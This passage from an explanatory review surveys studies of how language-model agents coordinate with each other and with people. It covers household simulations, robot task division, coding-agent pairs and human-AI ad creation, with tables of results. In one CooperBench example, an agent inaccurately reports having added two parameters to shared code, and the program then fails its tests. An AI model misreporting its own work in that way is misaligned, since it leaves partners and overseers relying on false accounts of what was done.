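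Riedl tried to separate useful differences from useless ones by measuring how well the agents' guesses predicted what they would do next. *Redundancy* is information that either of two agents' guesses provides alone, and *synergy* is information that only the two guesses together provide. Neither predicted success alone, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that partners need to share a goal while contributing different things. The result doesn't establish that synergy causes success, and an analysis of whether the added instruction helped by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

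The results also varied between models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents mostly failed to stop the total from swinging above and below the target. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to coordinate.

### Sharing housework with a simulated person

Household tasks involve more than choosing a target, because objects move and some jobs have to wait for others. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 such tasks in simulated homes. The same language model controlled both a robot and a simulated human, who couldn't send each other messages. Both could carry objects, but only the human could clean, fill or switch them on.

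The researchers varied whether each agent could see its partner's actions when the two were in the same room, and whether it had to predict the partner's next action before choosing its own. These are the results for DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of the four models.

| What the agents did | Tasks completed | Unnecessary rearrangements, as a share of actions | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
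| Neither saw nor predicted the partner's actions | 82.3% | 38.2% | 3,857 |
| Saw the partner's actions | 83.6% | 28.1% | 3,112 |
| Predicted the partner's next action | 75.2% | 35.0% | 5,486 |
| Saw and predicted | 78.4% | 26.7% | 3,927 |

Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models. Predicting the partner lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, but usually not because the agents duplicated more work, since unnecessary work fell in 11 of the 16. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents yielded to each other too readily. For example, if the robot wrongly expects the human to bring the plates, it may treat that job as done and leave the plates where they are.

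In the ball game, prediction helped agents split up, and if neither took a ball, they could still take it on the next step. In a household task, though, an agent can stop working because it believes the rest is being taken care of.

The robot completed between 52% and 61% of the subtasks in all 32 combinations of model and information. But in 25 of them, the simulated human did more planning alone after the robot had finished than the robot did after the human had finished. This is partly because only the human could clean, and a cup usually has to reach the sink before it can be cleaned.

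### Working with real people

*PARTNR* (2024), which introduced these household tasks, also tested them with 129 people. Each person worked alone or with a robot controlled by either another person or a language model.

| Who did the task | Simulation steps | Subtasks done by the robot | Actions that didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | – | 9% |
| Two people | 2,370 | 59% | 15% |
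| A person and Llama 3.1 70B | 4,268 | 16% | 12% |
| A person and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 3,443 | 26% | 13% |

Two people finished in 22% fewer steps than one person alone, but a person working with a language-model robot took 13% or 40% more steps than one person alone. The robots contributed too little to make up for the extra work of cooperating with them. Duplication doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since these teams wasted a smaller share of their actions than two people did. However, the robots also had fewer chances to duplicate work, because they did less than a robot controlled by a person.

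In simulated teams, where a language model also controlled the human, two agents wasted about four times the share of their actions that one agent wasted working alone. Real people, by contrast, could adapt to the robot's mistakes, and they completed more than 90% of the tasks with either model. Tests with two language models can therefore overstate how much work a model will duplicate with a person, and fail to show how much the person has to do to compensate for the model.

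The fine-tuned robot had learned by imitating successful runs of the larger model. It was more useful than the larger model, probably in part because it chose its actions 8.6 times faster. Both models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

Replacing simulated people with real ones doesn't always seem to change the outcome. In *COOPERA* (2025), which also used a household simulation, a robot's success rates ranged from 35% to 49% with six people taking part live, and from 32% to 50% when a language model acted on plans that real people had provided beforehand. Six participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

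Choosing who does each step can matter more than doing each step well. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) tested MICoBot, a method that a robot uses to discuss a task with a person and divide the steps so that the task gets done with little human effort. A person and a real robot poured out a package, assembled a toy car and packed a gift box. They succeeded in 77.8% of trials with MICoBot, compared with 27.8% when a language model directed the robot without it.

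The researchers estimated that the language model would have succeeded only 33.3% of the time even if the robot had never failed a step and the person had always agreed to help. Giving the robot every step it had any chance of completing would have raised success to only 44%, even with a fully cooperative person. A robot that takes on as much as possible can take steps it should have left to its partner. The two methods' success rates would fit 5 and 14 successes in 18 trials, so the sample may be small, but the gap between them is large.

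Coding agents can agree on who does what and still leave a gap. In one pair described in *CooperBench* (2026), an agent reported that it had added two parameters to a shared piece of code, and its partner didn't check. After they combined their work, one parameter was missing and the program failed its tests. Another pair exchanged no messages and wrote parts that couldn't load together. A human programmer might have noticed either problem, but these examples involve only agents, so they don't show how often that would happen.

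According to *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), language-model agents in many current collaborations respond to what people ask for instead of actively inferring what their partners intend. These agents don't choose a role themselves, so the person has to notice what is missing and assign it.

People may also change their own part to suit the AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports field experiments in which people made advertisements with either an AI agent or another person. Compared with people in human pairs, those with an AI partner made about 62% fewer direct edits to the text and 23% more edits to the images. They also submitted 50% more advertisements per person, although a team of one person and an AI submitted about 24% fewer than a team of two people.

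The paper interprets the change in editing as people shifting to work on images and delegating the text to the AI. If so, the partners took complementary roles, but perhaps because people handed over the writing rather than because the AI noticed what they had left undone.
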